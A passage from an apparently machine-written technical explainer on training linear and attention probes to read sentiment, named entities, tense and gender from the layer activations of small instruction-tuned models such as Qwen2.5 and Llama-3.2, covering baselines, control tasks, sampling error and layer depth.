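# Reading sentiment, named entities, tense and gender from the intermediate activations of small instruction-tuned language models

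## What an intermediate representation is

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of steps. The lists produced along the way are its intermediate representations. The model learns their contents during training, without anyone designing them. Researchers can use one such list to work out simple facts about the text, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a news item mentions London, whether a sentence is in the past tense, or whether the person it describes is a man or a woman. Some do this with a probe (a small classifier trained on the lists), others with a verbalizer (a second language model that receives the list and answers questions about it in words).

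Much of this work uses small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Small models take little computing power to run, and several companies publish their models' parameters. Public parameters matter because a commercial interface normally returns only a model's output, not its intermediate activations. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) focused on models with public parameters for this reason in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*.

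### One sentence through a small model

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct is a language model with about half a billion parameters. Before it processes a sentence such as "Maria loved London.", a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model works with. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens. Common English words usually get one token each, and rarer words are split into several. We assume here that the example sentence becomes four tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop.

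The model then looks up each token's row in a large table. That row, a vector of 896 numbers, is the token's embedding. The table takes up about 136 million parameters, more than a quarter of the model. At this point the vector for "London" is the same in every sentence that contains the word, so it contains no information about Maria or love.

This model adds context to each token's vector in its 24 layers, which all have the same two-step structure. The attention step computes, for each token, how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The second step, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes attention as mainly moving and combining information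 across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds to it. Barez and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention step but before the MLP (they leave out some rescaling operations to keep the formula simple). Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Applying the formula from the first layer upwards gives

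$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

with $h_0$ the embedding. So the original embedding is still a term in the sum halfway up the model, although a later layer can cancel part of it by adding the opposite. This is worth remembering when someone reads a property from the middle of a model, because the vector may still contain a good deal of the wording as well.

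After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final token and compares it with every row of the embedding table (this model uses the same table for input and output). The comparison gives one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write a longer answer, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

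In these models, attention at each token draws only on that token and earlier ones. The vector at "Maria" therefore cannot contain information about the later words "loved" or "London" at any layer. Researchers who want to know what a model represents about a sentence usually examine the vectors near its end, such as the one at the full stop, which can draw on the whole sentence.

### The object that researchers read

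From here on, an activation, also called a hidden state, is the vector a model holds for one token after one layer. The four-token sentence produces 4 × 24 = 96 activations in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, or 86,016 numbers. A typical reading uses just one activation, or an average over several tokens at a single layer.

The table gives the dimensions of some small models and, for comparison, two of the next size up. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the layer count for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. All other figures come from published configuration files compiled in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Width is the number of values in one activation. Layer numbers in the last column start from 1.

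| Model | Layers | Width | Layers at 40–60% depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 24 | 896 | 10–14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 1,536 | 12–16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36 | 2,048 | 15–21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 2,048 | 7–9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 3,072 | 12–16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | 15–21 |
| Qwen3-8B (next size up) | 36 | 4,096 | 15–21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (next size up) | 32 | 4,096 | 13–19 |

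Layer counts don't follow parameter counts closely. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has more than twice the parameters of the smallest Qwen model but only two thirds as many layers, and its vectors are more than twice as wide. Layer numbers are therefore a poor way to compare models, since layer 12 is halfway through the Qwen model and three quarters of the way through the Llama model. It is better to compare layers by depth, which is a layer's position as a share of all layers. "Mid-depth" here means roughly 40 to 60 percent.

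Papers number layers differently. Iyer and colleagues count the embedding as layer 0, so the output of the first layer is layer 1. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) leaves out the embedding and starts from 0, so the same output is layer 0. In a 24-layer model, "layer 14" is at 58 percent depth under the first convention and 63 percent under the second, and the gap is larger in shallower models. In the standard software for Qwen2 and Llama models, the stored output of the last layer has also gone through the final rescaling, while the outputs of earlier layers have not. This does not affect readings from the middle layers.

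Researchers also differ over which token to read. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, study properties of single words, so they take the activation at the word, or at its last token if the tokenizer has split it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average over all the tokens of a text. Iyer and colleagues take the final position of the whole input. Averaging uses evidence from the whole text but can dilute a property that one word carries. Reading a single late position depends on the model having moved the relevant information there.

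The 896 numbers are rarely informative one at a time. Barez and colleagues report that single units in a network often respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. A property such as positive sentiment tends to be represented by a pattern across many of the numbers, so reading it requires a trained instrument.

### Instruction tuning and the chat template

Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given "Is this review positive?", it may well continue with another question. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one by training it further on requests paired with good responses. For Qwen2.5, the Qwen Team first trained on 18 trillion tokens of text, then on more than a million example responses, and then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters towards responses that score better. The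 suffix "-Instruct" marks the resulting model, according to Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts*. The further training leaves the number of layers and the width unchanged, but it changes the parameter values and therefore the activations that a given sentence produces.

Instruction-tuned models also take input in a different format, a conversation in which software wraps each message in a chat template before it reaches the model. In the format described in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, each turn starts with an opening marker and the name of a role, followed by the message and a closing marker. The role is "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model, or "system" for general directions about tone and behaviour. The markers are control tokens, vocabulary entries that represent a function instead of ordinary text. Qwen2.5 has 22 of them. Templates differ between developers and between generations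 of the same model family. For example, Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes the Qwen3 template as much more sophisticated than the one for Qwen2.5.

If a user sends "Maria loved London.", the model receives the sentence's four tokens with other tokens before and after them. The template closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's, so someone who reads the activation at the final input token is reading a template token, not the full stop after "London". That activation can still hold information about the sentence, since attention can bring it forward, but the model must also produce the first word of its reply from that position.

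Adding a request to the input also affects what a reading measures. Iyer and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct either the raw text alone or the text with a prompt to identify its emotion. Of the configurations they tried, readings from the final position of the prompted input best matched the human emotion labels. Those readings may partly reflect the answer the model is about to give. Readings from the raw text alone come closer to testing what the model computes without being asked.

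### Four labels as questions

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) converted existing labelled datasets into yes/no questions for a verbalizer. Their target models have at least 8 billion parameters, but the questions suit a model of any size and show how little information each label requires.

Sentiment is whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable attitude. In one example, the question is whether a fragment of a film review, "contains no wit, only labored gags", is negative, and the answer is yes. Khan and colleagues pose the same task as a choice between "positive" and "negative" and leave out neutral texts, whereas Iyer and colleagues also use a version that adds "ambiguous" and "neutral" as options.

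A named entity is a particular person, place or organisation that a text refers to by name. For "Thousands of protesters have marched through London", the question is whether the text mentions London, and the answer is yes. This is much easier than the usual task of named entity recognition, where a system must find every name in a text and sort it by type. Here the question supplies the name, and a reader need only detect whether it occurred.

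For tense, the example question is whether "They played soccer yesterday" is in the present tense (no). The verb ending and the word "yesterday" both indicate past tense, so a correct reading doesn't show which of them it relies on. Li and Subramani instead look at individual words. They treat past tense as one of several inflections (grammatical forms of a word) and try to distinguish "jumped" from "jumping" using the activation at that word.

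Gender here means the gender of the person a text describes, not the writer's gender or the grammatical gender of nouns in French or German. Karvonen and colleagues give a short description of the writer Max Landis and ask whether the text is about a male person; the answer is yes. In this form, the label has only two values. A first name, a pronoun or a fact about a well-known person can each be enough to determine it.

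The chance rate is the accuracy expected from guessing each option equally often, which is one divided by the number of options. It is 50 percent for all four yes/no questions, 33 percent for a choice between past, present and future, and 25 percent for the four-way sentiment question. For the yes/no questions, Karvonen and colleagues put a wrong label into the question for a random half of the examples. This kept the number of "yes" and "no" answers about equal, so always answering "yes" would also score about 50 percent.

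Chance is too low a baseline when some answers are more common than others. Of the 36,308 Reddit comments that Iyer and colleagues use, 12,823 are labeled "neutral", so a reader that always answers "neutral" is right 35 percent of the time without using any activations. When the researchers asked their models directly for the four-way sentiment, six of the seven scored between 46 and 50 percent. That is nearly double the 25 percent expected by chance, but only 11 to 14 points above always answering "neutral". Small test sets also add noise. On 250 balanced yes/no questions, guessing scores between about 44 and 56 percent in nineteen tests out of twenty.

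### Recoverable, used, understood

A high score on such a question licenses less than it may seem to. Khan and colleagues warn that a model may encode information connected with an emotion and not use it in judging sentiment, and Barez and colleagues likewise separate what a probe can decode from what causes a model's behaviour. Three claims need separate evidence:

- A property is recoverable if a stated reader predicts it from the activation better than stated baselines do.
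- The model uses the property if changing that information in the activation changes the model's output in the expected way.
- The model understands the property if it applies it correctly across unfamiliar wordings and situations, and draws the inferences that a competent human reader would draw.

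## Training a probe to read a property

Researchers usually show that a property is recoverable from a model's activations by training a probe, a classifier that takes those activations as input. Training one takes little compute, because each labelled text passes through the model only once and the classifier is small enough to fit quickly. Interpreting the score takes more care, because a classifier trained on the words alone can often do well too.

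### The procedure

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, applied the whole procedure to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to read which of ten emotions a short description of a situation expresses. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled "angry". They took 4,000 descriptions from a crowdsourced dataset, 400 per emotion, and set aside a fifth for testing.

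They then ran each description through the model and saved the activations at all 29 levels (the embedding and the 28 layers). The model's parameters stay fixed, and training changes only the probe's weights. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

A description of 20 tokens yields 20 vectors per layer, but the classifier needs a single vector of fixed length. Pooling reduces the many to one. If $a_1, \dots, a_S$ are the activations of a text's $S$ tokens at one layer, the common choices are

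$$h^{\text{last}} = a_S, \qquad h^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} a_s, \qquad h^{\text{max}}_j = \max_s a_{s,j}.$$

Max pooling keeps the largest value of each activation coordinate across all tokens. It can preserve a signal that appears at a single word, such as a name, but the largest values may come from different tokens, so the pooled vector may not match the activation at any token. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes the probe's score as $\mathrm{softmax}(A\theta_q)^{\top}A\theta_v$, where the rows of $A$ are the token activations, $\theta_q$ sets the weights and $\theta_v$ reads the property.

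None of these methods is best on every dataset. The research group EleutherAI compared them on two models of about 2 billion parameters, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Mean pooling generally did better than the last token on one collection of datasets, which included product reviews, news topics and short biographies, and generally did worse on a second collection. An attention probe with eight sets of weights mostly outperformed mean pooling on the first collection but had no clear advantage over the last token on the second. On the biographies, a simpler attention probe gave weight to gender-related words, as one would hope. A probe that fails with one kind of pooling may therefore succeed with another.

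Bollepally and colleagues used the mean. They fitted a linear classifier at each layer and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, splitting the training texts into five parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the other four. Layer 11 scored highest (the next section covers how the reading varies with depth). They used the test set only once, after this comparison, and the probe named the right emotion for 63.6 percent of the unseen descriptions. They also varied the amount of training data. The probe reached 58.7 percent with 80 descriptions per emotion and 63.2 percent with 240, and the last 80 added only 0.4 points.

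### Finding a direction

For a label with two values, a linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation's numbers and turns it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ shifts the threshold. Logistic regression chooses both by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

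where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength $\alpha$ on data outside the test set. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this form on activations from the last token of a sentence. With more than two labels, each label gets its own weighted sum, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Alain and Bengio point out that the problem is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

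A simpler method needs no fitting. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, take the average activation of the positive texts, $\mu^+$, subtract the average of the negative texts, $\mu^-$, and use the difference as the direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

A text counts as positive if $\theta \cdot h$ is above the value halfway between the two averages. For test texts of the same kind as the training texts, the probe can also use a corrected direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages, which describes which coordinates tend to rise and fall together.

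An invented example with two-number activations shows how the methods differ.

| Text | Label | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | positive | (7, 4) |
| 2 | positive | (3, 1) |
| 3 | positive | (5, 1) |
| 4 | negative | (4, 4) |
| 5 | negative | (0, 1) |
| 6 | negative | (2, 1) |

The averages are $\mu^+ = (5, 2)$ and $\mu^- = (2, 2)$, so $\theta = (3, 0)$. The rule looks only at the first number and calls a text positive if it exceeds 3.5. That gets texts 2 and 4 wrong. The second number has the same average in both classes, so on its own it is useless, but within each class the two numbers rise together. Perhaps both go up with the length of the text. The covariance matrix picks this up:

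$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 8/3 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\theta = (4.5, -4.5).$$

The corrected rule subtracts the second number from the first and labels the text positive if the result exceeds 1.5. The differences are 3, 2 and 4 for the positive texts and 0, −1 and 1 for the negative ones, so the rule classifies all six correctly.

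Logistic regression finds $w$ in small steps. If all weights start at zero, every text has probability one half, and the first step moves $w$ along (0.75, 0), which is a quarter of $\theta$. The first step follows the difference of means whenever the classes have equal size. Later steps give more influence to the texts that the probe still gets wrong. Without a penalty, the direction on these six texts approaches (3, −2), which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, and the boundary approaches $3h_1 - 2h_2 = 5.5$. With the weights at exactly (3, −2) and $b = -5.5$, text 2 has a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82 of being positive, while text 4 has a score of −1.5 and a probability of 0.18.

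Logistic regression gives a new text at (6, 5) a 0.92 probability of being positive, but the corrected difference of means classifies it as negative because 6 − 5 is below 1.5. Both rules classified every training text correctly, which is why only accuracy on unseen texts counts. Marks and Tegmark found that the simple difference of means classified new statements about as accurately as other probes, and that intervening on its direction had more effect on the model's output.

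### What accuracy measures

It is tempting to read a score of 90 percent as the amount of information about the label that the model has put into the activation. Information theory rules this out. Let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the text and $A$ the activation. The mutual information $I(Y;A)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label once one has seen the activation. Since the model computes $A$ from $X$ without consulting the label, the data-processing inequality gives

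$$I(Y;A) \le I(Y;X).$$

A balanced yes/no label has one bit of uncertainty. If the text determines the label, it already contains that bit, and no layer can add to it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) go further in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If no two texts produce exactly the same vectors, one could in principle recover the text from the vectors, so the vectors contain as much information about the label as the text does. They consider this condition mild because vectors of real numbers almost never coincide by accident. On this view, we know how much information about sentiment the activations contain before training a probe.

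Information can be easier to read from some layers than from others. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file printed as rows of hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, "not bad" expresses mild approval, but a classifier that adds one weight for "not" and one for "bad" will tend to label it negative. If the model has already combined the two words by the middle layers, a weighted sum of the activation can be enough to classify the phrase correctly.

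In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a probe reading sentiment from activations reached an AUROC of 0.97, while a classifier using words and word pairs reached 0.83. The paper attributes the difference to negation and sarcasm. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probe accuracy measures how accessible a property is to a particular classifier trained on a particular number of examples. It is evidence about the model only when compared with the property's accessibility elsewhere, such as in the text's words and word pairs.

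### Baselines

The results of Bollepally and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters:

| Reader | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing among ten emotions | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the embeddings (layer 0) | 54.5 |
| Word-count classifier on the text | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The layer-11 probe scores 53.6 points above guessing and 9 points above a word-count baseline, so most of its gain over guessing can be achieved without a language model. For some pairs of emotions, the probe does no better than word counts. In telling "afraid" from "terrified", the probe scored 60.3 percent and the word counts scored 61.4 percent.

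Chance accuracy is a fair baseline here because the ten emotions are equally common. When they aren't, the baseline is the score from always predicting the most common class, as with the "neutral" Reddit comments above. The shuffled-label row checks the procedure by repeating the training with the labels in random order. This destroys any link between activation and label, so a score well above chance would point to a leak or a mistake. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this check and adds a separate text classifier to measure what the wording alone predicts, which the shuffled-label check does not test.

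The word-count classifier usually relies on TF-IDF weighting. As *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes it, TF-IDF turns each text into a list with one number per vocabulary word. Each number is how often the word occurs in the text, adjusted down for words that occur in most texts and up for rare ones. Logistic regression then takes this list as input in place of an activation. The same study also tried word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and text length alone, and used the strongest of them as its baseline.

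Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied a similar rule to Qwen3-1.7B, with four baselines built from the question's wording, topic and expected difficulty. A probe on the activation before the first word of the answer predicted whether the answer would be correct. It beat the best baseline by 3 points or less, which is within the variation between cross-validation folds. The probe had a larger lead, 7.4 points, when distinguishing refusals from wrong answers.

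A probe on the layer-0 embeddings is close to a word-count classifier, because the average of a text's embeddings depends only on which tokens it contains and how often. This is why the two rows in the table agree so well. The baseline also needs mean or max pooling. With last-token pooling, every text that ends in a full stop has the same layer-0 vector, so the probe falls to chance and any later layer looks good by comparison. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, used layer 0 to measure how much spelling information models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters add to a word's embedding. About 70 percent of the spelling information that a probe could read at the word itself, beyond simple cues such as the word's length, was already in the embedding.

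The remaining baseline is a network with the same architecture and random parameters. Random layers still mix their inputs in ways that a classifier can exploit. In Alain and Bengio's small network for recognising handwritten digits, probes on the layers reduced the error from 8 percent to 2 before the network had any training. In language, the effect depends on how much of the network one resets. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, trained a small neural-network probe to find and classify named entities from BERT, an older language model. The probe's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 84.8 for the trained model, 69.4 with random layers but the original embeddings, and 53.3 with everything random. Context that the model has learned to use therefore accounts for only 15.4 of the 84.8 points.

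In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave the probe the location of each name and trained it to predict only the type. Logistic regression on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) scored 87.8 percent. It scored 29.8 percent on a copy of the model with randomly reset weights, and always guessing the most common type would score 15.9 percent. A single random copy can score unusually high or low, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses 100 of them for a sentiment probe on BERT, all with the trained embeddings, and compares the trained model's score with the range of theirs.

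### Control tasks

A probe with enough parameters can also do well by memorising. If it has to mark verbs as past or present, it could learn word by word that "jumped" is past and "sings" is present, provided the activation still identifies the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Jumped" might always count as present and "sings" as past. The model's grammatical knowledge cannot help predict these labels, so a probe can score well only by identifying each word and remembering its label. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus what guessing would score on the rest.

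Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. With invented numbers:

| Probe | Tense | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| Neural network | 96 | 90 | 6 |

The neural network gains a point on tense, but it could have reached much of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found much the same when they probed an earlier language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The linear probe's accuracy was 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher, apparently because word identity was easier to read from the first layer.

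Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks reward probes for being bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising a lot of detail. They add that control tasks remove ambiguity, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same control label. Li and colleagues found that control scores depend on the model as well as on what the probe can learn by itself. Their logistic regression scored 48.8 percent on a control task with trained GPT-2 and 35.8 percent with the random copy. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard check in their 2026 survey.

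The method needs some adapting for labels that belong to a whole text, such as sentiment. If each text gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns carries over to unseen texts, and its control score falls to chance. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs across texts, such as the first name in a set of biographies or the film in a set of reviews. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, because its probes could have used position as a shortcut. Splitting the data differently can also block a shortcut. Acharya and colleagues grouped their examples by word, so that no word appeared in both the training and test sets.

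### Sampling error and the choice of layer

A test set is a sample, and the score on it varies. For accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ independent texts, the 95 percent margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 90 percent on 872 texts has a 95 percent margin of error of $1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/872} \approx 0.020$, or about 2 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. On the 800 test descriptions of Bollepally and colleagues, a score of 63.6 percent has a margin of about 3.3 points. Their 9-point lead over word counts is well outside sampling error, but the 2.7-point difference between their main probe and a version that sets many weights to zero could be due to sampling error.

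When two classifiers are tested on the same texts, it is better to compare them by counting the texts that only one of them gets right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among 872 texts only the probe is right on 40 and only the word-count classifier is right on 20. The difference in accuracy is 20/872, or 2.3 points, with a margin of about $1.96\sqrt{60}/872$, or 1.7 points. This is evidence that the probe is more accurate, even if the separate margins of the two scores overlap. The formulas assume independent texts, so fifty sentences from one template provide much less evidence than fifty independent sentences.

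Choosing the best layer by its test score tends to overstate accuracy, and error margins don't show this. Suppose probes on all 24 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 90 percent and their chance errors are independent. On 872 texts, the highest of the 24 scores would average about 92 percent. Trying three kinds of pooling and two classifiers on each layer gives 144 combinations, and the highest score would average nearly 93 percent, although the true accuracy would still be 90 percent.

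Real layers share much of their content through the residual stream, so their errors overlap and the inflation is usually smaller. Acharya and colleagues measured it at 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. It can be larger, as Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) found in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, which compared the two ways of choosing a layer in models of electrical brain recordings, using the same method. Selection on the test set raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, on scales that run to 1. Kazei notes a subtler form of inflation, in which a probe given the best of 29 layers tends to score slightly higher than a baseline given the best of only four variants, even when the activations add nothing.

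Every choice about a probe, including the layer, pooling, penalty strength and prompt wording, should be made on data other than the texts used for the final score. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which repeats the layer selection inside each training portion and scores the chosen layer on texts not used to choose it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the best cross-validated score on the training set, and uses the difference of means for the search because it is quick to compute.

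### Simple probes or strong ones

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple ones. They argue that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from an activation that preserves the whole input. Its success would then reflect the probe's own learning, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than read what the model has already made explicit in the activation.

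Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the advocates of simple probes and argue that one should always use the best probe available. A probe's average cross-entropy loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between activation and label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between extracting a property and learning the task. The argument is valid, but it proves less than it seems to, because the mutual information being estimated equals the information about the label in the text itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the model. They end by calling for a proper definition of "ease of extraction", which is what the advocates of simple probes wanted.

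Relying on linear probes alone is risky because they miss whatever the model encodes in a more complicated form. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe on DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, predicted the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 31.9 percent accuracy, barely above chance. An attention probe reached 88.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent when trained on random labels. Part of the attention probe's advantage over the linear probe may come from its freedom to choose which tokens to read, but someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that the information was missing. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent.

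A linear probe is not always simple. With 896 weights and a threshold, it can generally fit any labelling of 897 training texts. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) reports cases where linear probes overfit, and Leask and Al Moubayed warn that they can exploit accidental correlations and lack selectivity.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure effort directly. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and the data divided into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the total number of bits is

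$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{M}\,\sum_{j \in B_m} \log_2\frac{1}{q_m(j)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block and $q_m(j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before $B_m$ gives to the correct label of example $j$. A probe that catches on early keeps the total low. On ELMo's first layer, a neural-network probe scored 97.5 percent on parts of speech and 91.9 on the random control labels, which makes the two tasks look similar. The real labels took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones 515.

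Few of the newer studies of small models report such code lengths. A workable substitute is to report results for both a linear probe and a stronger one, each with a text-only baseline of similar power. Matching the baseline matters more as the probe gets stronger, because if a deep classifier reads the activations and the baseline only counts words, the model can get credit for work the classifier did.

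## How depth, model size and instruction tuning change the reading

Researchers often read from the middle layers by default. Bollepally and colleagues got their best emotion readings at layer 11 of 28, which is 39 percent of the way up Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Studies that compare many layers, models and tasks only partly support this default.

### Do the middle layers read best?

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) made a broad case for using the middle layers. They tested each layer's output as a summary of the text on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a public test suite for vectors that represent text. Ten are classification tasks, including tweet sentiment, Amazon reviews and emotion, and the rest involve grouping, ranking or comparing texts. None of the 32 tasks covers named entities, tense or gender.

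The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token as the Qwen models do, and BERT, in which every token can draw on the whole text. They also included Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near mid-depth.

This comparison favours the middle layers because it compares the best of many layers with one fixed layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, in which the intermediate layer is also fixed, for nine models on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The probes used the average over each text's tokens. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

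| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Normalised state, 60% depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B (next size up) | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B (next size up) | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
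| Gemma 3, 12B (larger still) | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

For the six models with up to 4 billion parameters, moving from the last layer to 60 percent depth gains only 0.2 points on average, and the smallest Llama model loses 1.1. The last column shows bigger gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points for the same six models. These come from reading the vector after the attention step, once the model has rescaled it for the MLP. The rescaling gives every token's vector a similar length, which may stop a few very long vectors from dominating the average. These figures are slightly too high because Odonnat and colleagues chose 60 percent after seeing which depths did best. With the rescaled vectors, the best depth was about 70 percent in the Qwen3 models and about 50 percent in the others.

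Depth mattered much more in Wu and Wei (2026), *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They probed every layer of seven Qwen2.5 base models for whether a short factual statement is true. For example, the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" has a false version ending in "United States Marine Corps". The two versions differ only in the answer, and the wrong answer is always true of someone else, so the wording alone provides little evidence of which is true. The probe read only the activation at the last token of the chat-formatted input and was trained on 100,000 labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.

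| Qwen2.5 size | Best layer | Depth | Error at last layer minus error at best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7B (next size up) | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |

In the three larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, the best layer was at 65 to 80 percent of the model's depth. In all seven models, readings from the first layer were close to chance, and the error rose again after the best layer. No model's best layer was the last one or fell between 40 and 60 percent of its depth.

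This result doesn't justify reading tense at layer 16 of the smallest Qwen model. To tell whether the statement about Darnell is true, the model has to retrieve a fact that isn't in the text, which plausibly takes more layers than detecting that a verb ends in "-ed". Reading only the last token may also matter, because an average over the text can still pick up evidence at many positions when the last one no longer holds it in readable form.

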